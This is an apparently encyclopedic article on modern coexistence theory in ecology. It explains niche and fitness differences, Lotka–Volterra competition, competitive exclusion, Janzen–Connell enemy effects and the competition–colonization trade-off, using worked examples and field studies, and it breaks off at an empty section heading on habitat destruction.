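# Modern coexistence theory: niche differences, fitness differences and the survival of weaker competitors

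## What ecologists mean by competition, exclusion and coexistence

Modern coexistence theory is a framework for explaining why some competing species persist together while others drive their competitors out. Peter Chesson and his colleagues built most of it, beginning in 1981 with a study of two species in a fluctuating environment. Barabás, D'Andrea and Stump (2018), in *Chesson's coexistence theory*, rank it among the leading frameworks of community ecology, the study of how the species living in one place affect each other. The theory centres on the distinction between niche differences and fitness differences. Niche differences are differences in what species eat, where they live or when they grow, and they help any species that has become rare. Fitness differences favour one competitor whether it is rare or common. A weaker competitor can survive if the help it gets when rare outweighs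 its average disadvantage.

In ecology, organisms can compete without fighting or even meeting. Two grasses compete when the roots of one take up nitrogen that the other would have used, and two owls compete if both eat the same voles. Members of one species also compete with each other (intraspecific competition), often more intensely than with members of other species (interspecific competition), because they need the same food and nest holes in the same weeks of spring. Most of what follows depends on comparing these two kinds of competition.

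### The Lotka–Volterra model

Vito Volterra and Alfred Lotka worked out the standard model of competition in the 1920s and early 1930s. For two species it consists of a pair of equations:

dN1/dt = r1 N1 (1 − α11 N1 − α12 N2)

dN2/dt = r2 N2 (1 − α22 N2 − α21 N1)

N1 and N2 are the abundances of the two species, and dN1/dt is the rate at which the abundance of species 1 changes. The growth rate r1 is the rate per individual that species 1 would have in an empty habitat. The α's are competition coefficients. Each individual of species 1 cuts the growth of its own species by a fraction α11, and each individual of species 2 cuts it by a fraction α12. The first subscript is the affected species and the second is the competitor. When the bracket equals 1, competition does not slow the growth of species 1. When it reaches 0, births balance deaths, and below 0 the population shrinks.

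A competition coefficient can look like an arbitrary number, but in some cases ecologists can derive it from what the species eat. Cui, Marsland and Mehta (2024), in *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology*, do this for consumers that live on several self-renewing resources. For each resource they multiply how heavily species 1 relies on it by how heavily species 2 depletes it, then add up the products. Energy-rich and plentiful resources count for more in the sum, and resources that regrow quickly count for less. So α12 is large when species 2 strips away the things that species 1 lives on. (They write the model with r inside the bracket, which makes their coefficients r times the ones above. Nothing else changes.)

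The model is a straight-line approximation because it assumes that each additional competitor does the same harm. Cui and colleagues compare it to the physics of elastic materials, which describes a spring well as long as it isn't stretched too far.

### Growing back from rarity

Left alone, species 1 grows until α11 N1 = 1, which gives an abundance of 1/α11. To find out whether it can live alongside a competitor, ecologists imagine that it has almost disappeared and ask whether it would increase. They call the rare species the invader and the species at its usual abundance the resident. A native wildflower down to its last few hundred plants is an invader in this sense, even if it was there first. The invasion growth rate is the invader's long-run growth rate per individual while its competitors are at their usual abundance.

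According to Barabás and colleagues, a "rare" invader is so scarce that it has no effect on the residents, yet numerous enough that chance births and deaths do not decide its fate. The residents must also have settled into a state where their long-run growth rates are zero.

In the Lotka–Volterra model, when N1 is close to 0 and species 2 is at its usual abundance, 1/α22, species 1 grows at the rate r1 (1 − α12/α22). Likewise, species 2 grows from rarity at the rate r2 (1 − α21/α11).

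In an example with r1 = r2 = 1, α11 = α22 = 1, α12 = 0.9 and α21 = 0.4, each species alone would settle at an abundance of 1. With species 2 resident at N2 = 1, species 1 grows at a per-capita rate of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 when rare. With species 1 resident at N1 = 1, species 2 grows at 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Because both recover when rare, a condition ecologists call mutual invasibility, neither can exclude the other. Setting both brackets to zero gives equilibrium abundances of N1 ≈ 0.16 and N2 ≈ 0.94. Species 1 is much the weaker competitor. It survives at about a sixth of the abundance it would reach alone, and when rare it takes about seven units of time to double, compared with little more than one for species 2.

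Chesson's framework relies on invasion growth rates because an ecologist can test, in any model or in a field plot, whether a rare species increases. The Lotka–Volterra equations, by contrast, may describe a real community badly when abundances swing widely. Cui and colleagues caution that although two species are guaranteed to coexist if each can increase when rare (mutual invasibility), some pairs coexist without meeting this condition, because a species that fails to establish from a few individuals may succeed from a large founding group.

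### Four outcomes

Competition between two species has four possible outcomes, and the signs of their invasion growth rates determine which one occurs. The numbers below are for r1 = r2 = 1 and α11 = α22 = 1.

| Condition | Example | Growth of species 1 when rare | Growth of species 2 when rare | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α12 < α22 and α21 < α11 | α12 = 0.9, α21 = 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | Both persist |
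| α12 > α22 and α21 < α11 | α12 = 1.1, α21 = 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.6 | Species 2 excludes species 1 |
| α12 < α22 and α21 > α11 | α12 = 0.9, α21 = 1.2 | 0.1 | −0.2 | Species 1 excludes species 2 |
| α12 > α22 and α21 > α11 | α12 = 1.1, α21 = 1.2 | −0.1 | −0.2 | First arrival wins |

Coexistence therefore requires each species to limit itself more than it limits its competitor. The conditions don't depend on the growth rates r1 and r2. If species 1 bred twice as fast and nothing else changed, an invasion growth rate of 0.1 would become 0.2, and one of −0.1 would become −0.2. In the first three rows of the table, faster breeding brings the outcome sooner but doesn't change it.

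"First arrival wins" is shorthand for the advantage of a head start in numbers. With α12 = 1.1 and α21 = 1.2, neither species can invade once the other is established. At equal growth rates, species 1 wins if it starts with more than a third of all individuals, and otherwise species 2 wins. Faster breeding can change the winner by building a head start. If both species start with the same small number of individuals, species 1 wins when growth rates are equal, but species 2 wins if it breeds several times faster and fills the habitat first.

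### Why being rare can help

Coexistence of this kind depends on negative frequency dependence, meaning that a species' growth rate falls as it becomes more common. In the worked example, let p be species 1's share of all individuals and N the total number of individuals of both species. Subtracting one bracket from the other shows that species 1 outgrows species 2 by N (0.1 − 0.7p). Species 1 therefore grows faster than species 2 when it makes up less than a seventh of the community and slower when it makes up more, so its share always returns to one seventh. It has the advantage when rare because its members then meet almost only species 2, which competes with them at a strength of 0.9, while members of species 2 mostly meet each other and compete at the full strength of 1.

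Negative frequency dependence protects a species only if it is strong enough to lift the invasion growth rate above zero. If α12 rises from 0.9 to 1.1, the difference in growth rates becomes N (−0.1 − 0.5p). At N = 1, species 1 lags by nearly 0.6 when it is common and by only 0.1 when it is rare. It therefore dies out, even though rarity helps it a great deal.

### Competitive exclusion

Competitive exclusion occurs when one competitor disappears because another keeps growing at its expense. The biologist Garrett Hardin gave the idea its usual name and best-known wording, "Complete competitors cannot coexist", in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle* (1960). He claimed that if two populations that do not interbreed occupy the same niche in the same territory, and one multiplies even slightly faster, the faster one will eventually displace the other completely. Ecologists had been calling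 this "Gause's principle" after Georgy Gause, who ran competition experiments in the 1930s. Hardin thought this credit was misplaced because Gause had acknowledged Volterra and Lotka, and the American naturalist Joseph Grinnell had stated the idea clearly in 1904.

A model from Barabás and colleagues shows why one species excludes the other when both are limited by the same single factor. Both species need nest sites, and F is the fraction of sites that are empty. Each species has a per capita growth rate of bF − m, where b is its birth rate and m its death rate, so it breaks even when F = m/b. Suppose both have b = 1, with m = 0.2 for species 1 and m = 0.3 for species 2. Species 1 keeps filling sites until only 20% are empty. Species 2 needs 30% empty to hold steady, so it shrinks at a rate of 0.1 per unit of time until it is gone.

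A nest occupied by either species does the same harm to species 1, so α11 = α12 in the Lotka–Volterra equations. The same is true for species 2, so α21 = α22. The two conditions for coexistence then become α11 < α21 and α21 < α11, which cannot both be true.

The principle is hard to test in nature because, as Hardin admitted, an ecologist who finds two similar species living together will look for a difference he had missed rather than give the principle up. Hardin defended this by comparing the principle to Newton's first law, which nobody can test in isolation either. The laboratory evidence he cited was Thomas Park's work with two species of flour beetle in closed containers. Over more than a decade, one species always eliminated the other, but the winner varied even when Park tried to hold conditions fixed. That is what one would expect if each species strongly suppressed the other and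 small accidents decided which got ahead, though Hardin left the interpretation open.

### Persisting and disappearing slowly

Exclusion can take a very long time. Hardin illustrated it with a bank that has two depositors, one earning 2% compound interest and the other 2.01%. Whenever their combined funds reach two million dollars, the bank takes away one million, in proportion to what each depositor holds. In the end the depositor earning 2.01% has everything. But if they start with equal deposits and interest is paid yearly, it takes about 7,000 years for the poorer account to shrink to half the size of the richer one, and about 140,000 years to shrink to a millionth of its size.

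Two competing species can both look healthy in ten years of records while one slowly loses ground to the other, so a long period of living together is weak evidence that they will continue to do so. In stable coexistence, each species tends to recover when something makes it rare. A species that is slowly being excluded does not recover. If a disturbance halved its share of the community, that share would keep shrinking from its new, lower level. Chesson (2000), in *Mechanisms of Maintenance of Species Diversity*, uses the term "unstable coexistence" for such cases, in which diversity slowly decays.

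### The paradox of the plankton

Similar species often live side by side, although in theory exclusion seems almost unavoidable. In *The Paradox of the Plankton* (1961), the zoologist G. E. Hutchinson considered phytoplankton, the microscopic algae that drift in open water. Nearly all of them live on light, carbon dioxide and the same dissolved nutrients, and constant mixing keeps the water almost uniform. Enrichment experiments had shown that natural waters are very short of nutrients in summer, so competition should be severe and one species should exclude the rest. Yet dozens may share a small volume of water.

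Hutchinson himself answered by comparing how long one species takes to replace another with how long the environment takes to change. Laboratory animals under constant conditions finish competing before the environment changes. Birds and mammals replace each other so slowly that each species must cope with the full range of conditions. Algae, with generations of days or weeks, fall in between, so the season may change before one species has replaced the others. He noticed that the main supporters of competitive exclusion had worked either in laboratories or on vertebrates in the field, while its main critics had studied insects.

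Barabás and colleagues reject the argument, taken up by many ecologists, that change by itself prevents exclusion, and their nest-site model shows the flaw. However much F fluctuates as storms destroy sites, every change in F raises or lowers the growth of both species by the same amount. The growth rate of species 2 therefore stays exactly 0.1 per unit of time below that of species 1. If death rates also change with the seasons, favouring each species in turn, the outcome depends on the average rates. Fluctuations can rescue weaker competitors, but only where the species respond to them in suitably different ways.

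Hutchinson also recognised that a community that never settles should lose species by chance, yet mud from Linsley Pond in Connecticut showed the same dominant diatoms (algae with glassy shells) persisting together for centuries or even millennia. Chance alone would act slowly. He calculated that a species with a billion individuals in a small lake, with births and deaths evenly matched, would have a 1% risk of dying out over 220 million generations. A competitive disadvantage would act much faster. A species that lost 1% of its numbers per generation would fall from a billion individuals to one in about 2,100 generations, or 40 years at a generation a week. So either the diatoms of Linsley Pond had almost implausibly similar competitive abilities, or something helped each species when it became rare.

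Hutchinson suggested that two competitors might coexist if a predator held back only one of them, or if the more efficient alga needed a vitamin that the less efficient one released into the water. He doubted that such effects could explain how tens of species coexist.

Since then ecologists have proposed several mechanisms for coexistence. From 1970 they considered natural enemies that hold back whichever species is most common, and from 1971 weaker competitors that spread faster or find refuges. They added fluctuating resources in 1976 and, in 1981, the storage effect, in which a species stores the gains of good years to survive bad ones. Chesson then gave all of these a common measure, which let ecologists test them in experiments and also argue about whether the measure was right. More recently, researchers have applied the same reasoning to Neanderthals and modern humans, and it bears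 on whether people could persist alongside more capable AI.

In any of these cases, the weaker competitor survives only if the mechanism helping it is strong enough to offset its competitive disadvantage. In the worked example, species 1 survives as long as each member of species 2 harms species 1 less than it harms other members of species 2. At α12 = 0.99, species 1 persists at under 2% of the abundance it would have alone, and at 1.01 it dies out.

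## Natural enemies that hold back the most common species, from 1970

Hutchinson had doubted that predators that hold back a single competitor could allow dozens of species to coexist. Soon afterwards, Daniel Janzen (1970) and Joseph Connell (1971) independently proposed an effect that works on every species at once. They wanted to explain why hundreds of tree species share a tropical forest when all need light, water and the same soil nutrients.

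They argued that the insects that eat a tree's seeds and the fungi that rot its seedlings build up beneath its crown, where most of its seeds fall. Many of these enemies attack only that species. Seeds and seedlings close to the parent therefore die in much greater numbers than those further away. When a tree in that spot dies, the sapling that fills the gap probably belongs to another species. A common species has adults nearly everywhere, so almost all of its seeds land among its enemies, while a rare species has few adults, so most places are free of its enemies.

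Ecologists call these deaths Janzen–Connell effects. They use a broader term, conspecific negative density dependence, for any case in which a plant does worse among neighbours of its own species. Enemies are one cause, and competition for the same resources is another.

### How large a disadvantage specialist enemies can offset

In a simple model, a strong and a weak tree species together fill a forest. Each strong tree produces x viable seeds for every one that a weak tree produces. When an adult dies, a randomly drawn seed on the site replaces it. If the weak species is rare, its seeds escape attack, and enemies destroy a fraction a of the strong species' seeds everywhere, then a strong tree has x(1 − a) surviving seeds for each one of a weak tree. The weak species increases if x(1 − a) is below 1, or equivalently if x is less than 1/(1 − a).

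With a = 0.5, specialist enemies can offset a twofold disadvantage, and with a = 0.9 a tenfold one. If x = 3 and a = 0.8, a strong tree has only 0.6 surviving seeds for every one from a weak tree, so the weak species gains about 1.7 sites for every site it loses. As it spreads, its enemies spread with it, and its growth slows until the two species balance. The strong species can always recover from rarity, because it produces more seeds and, when rare, also escapes its enemies. If x = 3 and a = 0.5, the weak species gains only two sites for every three it loses and dies out, though more slowly than it would without the enemies.

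This calculation assumes that seeds scatter evenly over the forest. In reality many fall beneath their parent, where even a rare tree has enemies. *The functional form of specialised predation affects whether Janzen–Connell effects can prevent competitive exclusion* (Smith, 2022) gives equations that account for this. In one version, enemies kill a fixed fraction of the seeds that lie within a fixed distance of an adult of the same species. For two species and a = 0.9, the equations give a limit of tenfold if all seeds scatter, about sixfold if half do, and about 3.5-fold if one in ten does.

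Janzen and Connell emphasised that enemies cluster around parent trees. According to *Resolving conceptual issues in Modern Coexistence Theory* (2022), Simon Stump and Chesson showed in 2015 that this clustering generally undermines coexistence. Smith found an exception when each additional adult nearby adds to deaths among offspring. Limited seed dispersal then makes almost no difference, because the seeds of a common species fall among many adults of their own species, while those of a rare species fall beneath only one.

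### Why a generalist enemy may not help

A generalist enemy attacks both species. If it destroys a fraction b of the rare species' seeds, the weak species survives only when x is below (1 − b)/(1 − a). The table shows how quickly the protection disappears as b rises when enemies destroy 90% of the common species' seeds (a = 0.9).

| Share of the rare species' seeds destroyed | Largest disadvantage the rare species can survive |
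|---|---|
| 0% | tenfold |
| 50% | fivefold |
| 80% | twofold |
| 90% | none |
| 95% | none: it must produce more than twice as many seeds as its rival |

In the last row, the enemy does more harm to the weaker competitor. This can happen when a common species tolerates an enemy and supports large numbers of it, which then attack a more vulnerable neighbour. The ecologist Robert Holt called this effect "apparent competition", because one species harms another through their shared enemy much as it would by eating the other's food. A disease that one human population tolerates better than another could act in the same way.

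Some generalist predators help weaker competitors survive. In *Ecological Niches and Diversity Maintenance*, Chesson describes predators that kill mainly the dominant competitor. The dominant species then needs more food to replace its losses, which narrows its advantage. He also notes that a single predator that switches to whichever prey is common can have much the same effect as several specialists.

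### Enemies and food as parallel sources of niche difference

Chesson and Kuang (2008), in *The interaction between predation and competition*, analysed a model with three levels (resources, the species that consume them, and the predators of those species). They concluded that competition and predation are equally able to limit diversity or promote it. This contradicted the usual view among ecologists, who had treated competition for resources as the force that limits diversity and predation as something that modifies it.

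The reason is that a growing population harms itself and its competitors both by using up food and by feeding predators, which then become more numerous. Two species can coexist if each of these effects, or the two combined, does more harm to the species that caused it. Chesson's niche overlap, ρ, measures how strongly two species limit each other compared with how strongly they limit themselves, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (equally strongly). The weaker species persists if its rival's average advantage is less than 1/ρ. In the example of the two trees, 1 − a corresponds to ρ.

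The measure combines overlap in food with overlap in enemies, giving more weight to the stronger source of limitation. If two species overlap by only 0.2 in the food they use, and food alone limits them, the weaker can survive a fivefold disadvantage. Adding predators that attack both alike and account for nine tenths of the total limitation on each would raise the combined overlap to 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.92, provided the species are equally sensitive to both kinds of limitation. The weaker species could then survive a disadvantage of only about 9%. With the same weights, two trees with identical resource needs but entirely separate enemies would have an overlap of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1, and the weaker could survive a tenfold disadvantage.

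Large predators offer fewer opportunities for this kind of niche separation than food does, because there are normally fewer species of predator than of prey. But Chesson thinks diseases and parasites can give their hosts distinct niches as readily as resources can.

### Tests in forests

Field experimenters usually plant seeds or seedlings at different distances from adults of the same species, or at different densities, and count the survivors. Liza Comita and colleagues pooled the published experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis and found that survival was higher away from adults of the same species. Smith cites two other measurements of the effect. In a later study of 52 tree species, Song and colleagues found that growing near adults of the same species cut seedling survival by about 63% on average. In an earlier study, Patricia Alvarez-Loayza and John Terborgh found losses of nearly 100%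 in an Amazonian forest. If the 63% cut applied wherever a dominant competitor grew, it would offset a disadvantage of about 2.7-fold for weaker competitors.

Higher mortality near the parent doesn't guarantee that other species take over the spot. If 1,000 seeds fall beneath a tree and 90% die, 100 remain, while a more distant patch that receives 20 seeds has 20 even if none die. *Adult conspecific density affects Janzen-Connell patterns by modulating the recruitment exclusion zones* describes an early modelling argument of this kind, in which the number of seeds under the parent outweighs their poor survival.

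Distance experiments also do not show directly that a species does better when it is rare, and researchers can hardly thin out a forest tree over a large enough area to test this. In *The effect of soil-borne pathogens depends on the abundance of host tree species*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2015) instead compared sites where a subtropical tree, *Ormosia glaberrima*, already differed in abundance. They concluded that Janzen–Connell effects gave the tree an advantage where it was scarce. This comparison is closer to the invasion test of coexistence than distance experiments are, but it covers only one species.

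A further prediction is that enemies should have stronger effects in the tropics, where there are more tree species. Joseph LaManna and colleagues reported in 2017 that plant diversity increases with the strength of negative density dependence across the world's forests. Critics objected that such comparisons relied on static data, or counts of saplings and adults at one moment. If only seed supply mattered, a patch with ten adults should have ten times as many saplings as a patch with one. But the adults in a patch may not be the parents of its saplings, since seeds arrive from elsewhere and parents die. This mismatch flattens the statistical relationship between adults and saplings, so crowded patches appear to have too few saplings per adult even if enemies killed none. The bias is especially strong for rare species.

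Hülsmann, Chisholm and colleagues (2024), in *Latitudinal patterns in stabilizing density dependence of forest communities*, avoided the problem by following individual trees. They used repeated censuses, about five years apart, of 23 forest plots from the tropics to the temperate zone. Each plot covered 6 to 52 hectares and held about 10,000 to 500,000 mapped trees. For saplings 1 to 10 cm thick, they estimated how much more neighbours of the same species raised the risk of death than neighbours in general did. This difference matters for coexistence because crowding that harms all species equally gives rare species no advantage.

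Neighbours of the same species raised sapling mortality, on average, at all sites but one. When their density rose from the first to the third quartile for each species, a sapling's annual risk of death increased by 6.6% in relative terms. On average, one additional small neighbour a metre away raised the annual risk by 0.41% in tropical forests and 0.26% in temperate ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

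They did find a difference between rare and common species in tropical forests, where the same extra neighbour raised the risk by 0.76% for a species with one tree per hectare and by 0.30% for a species with 100. They found no such pattern in temperate forests. Hülsmann and colleagues think the likeliest explanation is that density dependence keeps some tropical species rare, but they could not rule out that being common weakens density dependence. For instance, enemies may be so widespread around a common species that one more neighbour makes little difference.

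The 6.6% is much smaller than the losses in the seedling experiments, but it is not an estimate of a, because it comes from saplings that had already survived the seed and seedling stages and compares moderately different densities rather than the presence and absence of enemies. A complete estimate would include the effect at every stage of a tree's life.

Hülsmann and colleagues also found that species differed greatly in how much they suffered from their own kind, with a standard deviation about as large as the mean. In earlier simulations, variation above 40% of the mean tended to reduce diversity, and 19 of the 22 sites with the expected average effect exceeded that level. Hülsmann and colleagues caution that the two figures are not directly comparable, partly because year-to-year changes in enemy numbers may inflate the measured variation. Still, Miranda, Carvalho and Dionisio also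 found that greater variation reduces diversity, in *Lower Within-Community Variance of Negative Density Dependence Increases Forest Diversity* (2015). The species that suffer least from their enemies tend to become the most common, and a rare species gains little from having few enemies if its main competitor also has few.

### Equal and unequal competitors

A forest may hold a thousand tree species, and whether enemies can keep that many together is a separate question. In *Tropical forests can maintain hyperdiversity because of enemies*, Levi, Barfield and colleagues (2019) simulated forests on square grids of 40,000 to 2.56 million trees. At each step a randomly chosen tree died and another randomly chosen tree supplied its replacement. If a tree of the replacement's species already stood within a set distance of the gap, the program rejected the replacement 95% of the time and drew again.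 Apart from this exclusion zone, all the species were identical.

Without exclusion zones, chance alone drove the simulated forests towards a single species. With a zone one tree crown wide around each adult, the largest forest kept all of its 1,000 initial species through 200 billion replacements, or about 16 million years. A weaker rule, which only barred a dead tree's own species from replacing it and failed half the time, still kept far more species than chance alone.

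In *Janzen-Connell Effects Are a Weak Impediment to Competitive Exclusion*, Chisholm and Fung (2020) reproduced the high diversity when all species were equally fit. When fitness varied between species, enemies maintained substantially fewer species, and enlarging the forest added far fewer. Because real species differ in fitness, Chisholm and Fung concluded that enemies alone probably do not explain tropical diversity.

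An equation from Levi and colleagues helps explain why the two results are compatible. Let S be the number of equally common species and E the number of tree positions in the exclusion zone. A very rare species is (S − 1)/(S − E − 1) times as likely to gain a tree as to lose one. A zone one crown wide covers nine positions, so E = 9. The rare species' advantage is then 0.9% with 1,000 species, 10% with 100 and 90% with 20. An advantage of 1% or less can counter random drift in a large forest, because drift does not favour any species, but it cannot save a species whose seeds are 20% less likely than those of its competitors to win a site.

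The tenfold limit for two species and the 10% advantage among 100 species come from the same mechanism. When one species dominates, its enemies cover the whole forest and destroy its seeds everywhere. In a forest with 100 equally common species, each species' enemies cover only about 9% of the ground, so each species loses few seeds and a rare species that loses none has only a small advantage. If competitive abilities differ widely, the weakest species disappear and the survivors become more common, until their enemies hold them back enough that no more species disappear.

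Chisholm and Fung estimated how widely fitness varies among the trees of Barro Colorado Island in Panama. Smith takes a figure from them that implies half of all pairs of species would differ in fitness by more than 2.6-fold. Differences this large make the objection serious, but it also depends on how enemies kill. Levi's group and Chisholm and Fung both assumed that a seed faces the same risk whether one adult of its own species stands nearby or ten. Smith cites field evidence that the risk increases with each additional adult and fades gradually with distance.

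Smith compared these assumptions in simulations starting with 300 species of unequal fitness. The version in which deaths add up and fade with distance kept the most species in every case. It was also much less sensitive to differences in fitness when enemies were weak or moderate. In that version, a very common species' losses keep rising as it becomes more common, whereas under a fixed risk they level off. The real effect may lie between the two, since Smith also cites a study that found that each additional adult adds less than the one before. His simulations leave out chance extinctions, which particularly threaten rare species.

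In all of these models, every species has enemies of about the same strength. Levi and colleagues point out that a species that resists its enemies could reproduce beneath its own adults and monopolise the space, which they suggest is how some tropical forests come to consist mostly of one species. Chesson gives a similar explanation for some invasive species, which face few effective enemies in the region they invade. For such a competitor, a is close to 0, and enemies can offset only a very small disadvantage.

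## Weaker competitors that spread faster or live in refuges, from 1971

Even a strong competitor with no effective enemies leaves some ground empty, because fires, storms and ordinary deaths keep opening space that it takes time to reach. A weaker species that gets there sooner, or that lives where the stronger one cannot, may survive even if it loses every time the two meet.

This line of theory began with several rare predatory ant species in Colorado. They overlapped less in their habitats than chance would predict, as if they competed, although they were so scarce that they should hardly ever have met. Levins and Culver (1971), in *Regional Coexistence of Species and Competition between Rare Species*, modelled a region as a set of similar patches and counted occupied patches instead of individuals. Local populations die out from time to time and colonists from other patches replace them,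 so some patches are always empty. Two species can therefore share a region even if all its patches are alike. Even if each species would occupy only 1% of the patches by itself, though, one can still exclude the other by roughly doubling its rate of local extinction wherever they meet.

### A species that loses every local contest

Alan Hastings in 1980 and David Tilman in 1994 studied a harsher version, in which the stronger species takes over any patch it reaches, at once and without fail. Let p1 and p2 be the fractions of patches that the stronger and weaker species occupy:

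dp1/dt = c1 p1 (1 − p1) − m p1

dp2/dt = c2 p2 (1 − p1 − p2) − m p2 − c1 p1 p2

Each occupied patch sends out colonists at rate c1 or c2, and they land at random. Disturbance or death empties patches at rate m. The stronger species can settle in any patch it doesn't already hold, so p2 doesn't appear in its equation. The weaker species can settle only in empty patches, and it loses patches to the stronger one at rate c1 p1.

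Setting the first equation to zero gives p1 = 1 − m/c1, which leaves a fraction m/c1 of the patches free of the stronger species. When the weaker species is rare, its growth rate per occupied patch is then c2 (m/c1) − m − c1 (1 − m/c1), which simplifies to c2 m/c1 − c1. This is positive only if

c2 > c1²/m

With c1 = 0.2 and m = 0.1, the stronger species fills half the patches, and the weaker one survives only if c2 is above 0.4, more than twice c1. If the stronger species fills 90% of the patches, the weaker one must colonize more than ten times as fast, and at 99%, more than a hundred times as fast. In general, the ratio of c2 to c1 must exceed 1 divided by the fraction of patches that the stronger species leaves free.

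One factor of c1/m comes from the scarcity of free patches, and the other from the shorter time the weaker species holds each patch. In the example, it holds a patch for five units of time on average instead of ten, because the stronger species takes over its patches as often as disturbance empties them. If c2 = 0.8, each patch produces four colonists in that time and half of them find a free patch, so the number of patches a rare weaker species occupies doubles each generation. It eventually occupies a quarter of all patches. The stronger species still occupies half, as it would alone, and recovers from rarity regardless of the weaker species.

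The weaker species can therefore persist even if it never wins a contest, because it can live in patches the stronger species does not occupy. The more of the landscape the stronger species fills, the faster the weaker one must colonize. If disturbance stopped (m = 0), the stronger species would eventually hold every patch, and the weaker one would die out however fast it colonized.

Faster colonization can let the weaker species persist, even though faster breeding can't turn exclusion into coexistence in the Lotka–Volterra model, because colonization rates also change the competition coefficients. *Generalizing clusters of similar species as a signature of coexistence under competition* points out that the patch model can take Lotka–Volterra form. With c1 = 0.2, c2 = 0.8 and m = 0.1, the coefficients in that form are α11 = 2, α12 = 0, α21 = 1.43 and α22 = 1.14. The weaker species has no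 effect on the stronger one, and the stronger one limits itself more than it limits the weaker, so both persist. At c2 = 0.3, α21 would be 2.5, and the weaker species would die out.

Tilman showed that any number of species can coexist in this way if better competitors are poorer colonizers by a wide enough margin. The margin required grows quickly down the competitive ranking. Hastings, McCann and Gellner (2025), in *Competition–colonization trade-off can explain any observed abundances and assumed competitive hierarchies*, give a formula for the colonization rates needed to produce any chosen set of abundances. For four species that occupy 25%, 25%, 25% and 12.5% of the patches, ranked from strongest to weakest competitor, the rates must be about 1.3, 2.7, 8 and 32 times m. They also note that if a modeller draws the colonization rates at random, only about half the species survive.

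### When displacement is uncertain or slow

A seed cannot displace an adult tree. Yu and Wilson (2001), in *The competition-colonization trade-off is dead*, argued that if young plants compete only to replace adults that have died of other causes, the trade-off alone does not produce coexistence. In the simplest case, colonists can settle only in empty patches, and one species excludes the other, as in the nest-site model. The winner is the faster colonizer, which was supposed to be the weaker competitor.

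Between these extremes, a colonist of the stronger species displaces the weaker one with some probability. The table gives the results for the stronger species in the example (c1 = 0.2, m = 0.1), assuming that the weaker species never displaces it.

| Chance that a colonist of the stronger species takes over an occupied patch | The weaker species persists if it colonizes more than | The stronger species persists if the weaker one colonizes less than |
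|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 times as fast | no limit |
| 50% | 1.5 times as fast | no limit |
| 25% | 1.25 times as fast | 1.5 times as fast |
| 10% | 1.1 times as fast | 1.125 times as fast |
| 0% | equally fast | equally fast |

The weaker species survives more easily when the stronger one is less certain to displace it, but if the chance of displacement is below 50%, the stronger species is also at risk, and the range of conditions in which both survive narrows until it vanishes. According to Connolly and Muko (2003), most theory about animals that live fixed to the seabed had assumed either that adults kept their space or that a strict competitive ranking determined the outcome. Calcagno, Mouquet and colleagues (2007) wrote *Coexistence of species via a trade-off between colonization and competitive abilities* in response to critics whose main objections included the strict ranking. They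 had published a model without that ranking the year before. Conditions for coexistence are harder to derive in that model, as *Coexistence coalitions in propagule disperser quasi-communities* (2026) notes, but any equilibrium with all species present has been stable in the cases examined so far.

Displacement also takes time. Near Cedar Creek in Minnesota, ragweed dominates abandoned fields until a slower-growing grass draws soil nitrogen down to levels at which ragweed dies. Pacala and Rees (1998), in *Models Suggesting Field Experiments to Test Two Hypotheses Explaining Successional Diversity*, added this delay to the patch model. The weaker species could settle in patches the stronger one had only recently reached and keep producing colonists there until the stronger one excluded it.

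If the stronger species fills 90% of the patches and exclusion within a patch is instant, then by their formula the weaker species must colonize ten times as fast as the stronger one. If exclusion takes a tenth as long as the average time between disturbances, about four times as fast is enough. If the two times are equal, the weaker species can survive while colonizing only about a third as fast. Pacala and Rees call this opportunity the "successional niche". The weaker species now survives by growing better than its competitor for a short time after each disturbance, rather than by arriving where its competitor is absent, so it isn't the weaker one under all conditions.

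### Measuring the trade-off

An annual plant with a fixed amount of energy can make many small seeds or a few large ones, and seedlings from large seeds usually outcompete those from small seeds. Annual plants therefore seem to suit the theory. In *Coexistence and Relative Abundance in Annual Plant Assemblages*, Levine and Rees (2002) ran simulations using measured versions of both relationships, and the species did not coexist, even with the habitat divided into 10,000 patches.

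In the competition experiments, a species with seeds twice as heavy as its rival's had about 1.5 times as much effect on the rival as the rival had on itself. The lighter-seeded species had about 0.65 times as much effect on the heavier-seeded one as that species had on itself. Coexistence requires the product of these two effects to be less than 1, and 1.5 × 0.65 is about 1. In the equation for these effects, the product is exactly 1 whatever the seed sizes are. A species with smaller seeds can produce more of them, but they compete less well. This trade-off doesn't make the two species limit themselves more than they limit each other.

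Levine and Rees got many species to coexist when they imposed a strict ranking, in which a species with even slightly larger seeds always won. The species with the largest seeds then became the most common, but in field surveys from Spain, Britain and Arizona, small-seeded species were usually the most common.

Laboratory evidence is more favourable to the trade-off. Cadotte, Mai and colleagues (2006), in *On Testing the Competition-Colonization Trade-Off in a Multispecies Assemblage*, worked with 13 species of microscopic animals and protozoa. They put each species into one of five bottles joined in a ring by tubes and timed how long it took to reach all five, from one week to more than five weeks. Then they grew all 78 pairs together for eight weeks and ranked the species by how often they survived and how often their competitor died out. Better competitors were generally slower colonizers,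 with a correlation of −0.74.

That is good evidence that the trade-off exists in this group, but not that it lets the species coexist. The species came from different sources and had spent at least 1,000 generations apart. In an earlier experiment with linked bottles, the best colonizers were eventually outcompeted, probably because nothing disturbed the bottles. Cadotte and colleagues also list several field studies that did not find the trade-off, including one of 15 wind-dispersed species in the daisy family. They think such studies measured only how far seeds travel, even though colonizing also requires a newly arrived population to grow.

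*Ecological succession and the competition-colonization trade-off in microbial communities* reports a closer match to the theory in bacteria. On a chip of connected chambers, *Escherichia coli* persisted as a fugitive by spreading faster than *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, the better competitor. Speed wasn't the only reason the weaker species survived, because clumps of bacteria in the corridors also kept competitors from moving through. On a Californian shore, Sousa (1979) followed three species of red algae on boulders that waves sometimes overturn. More of their local populations died out or became newly established than stayed the same size, and the species persisted by colonizing freshly cleared surfaces.

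Counting how common each species is can't test the theory. Hastings and colleagues proved that if the colonization rates can be chosen freely, any set of abundances fits the basic model, whichever species is assumed to be the strongest. Levine and Rees could reject a version of the model because they had taken those rates from seed sizes. Pacala and Rees proposed a more direct test, in which seeds of both species are scattered so thickly that every site receives both. If the weaker species then nearly disappears, it had depended on reaching sites first, and if it persists, it has a successional niche.

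### Habitat destruction and the extinction debt

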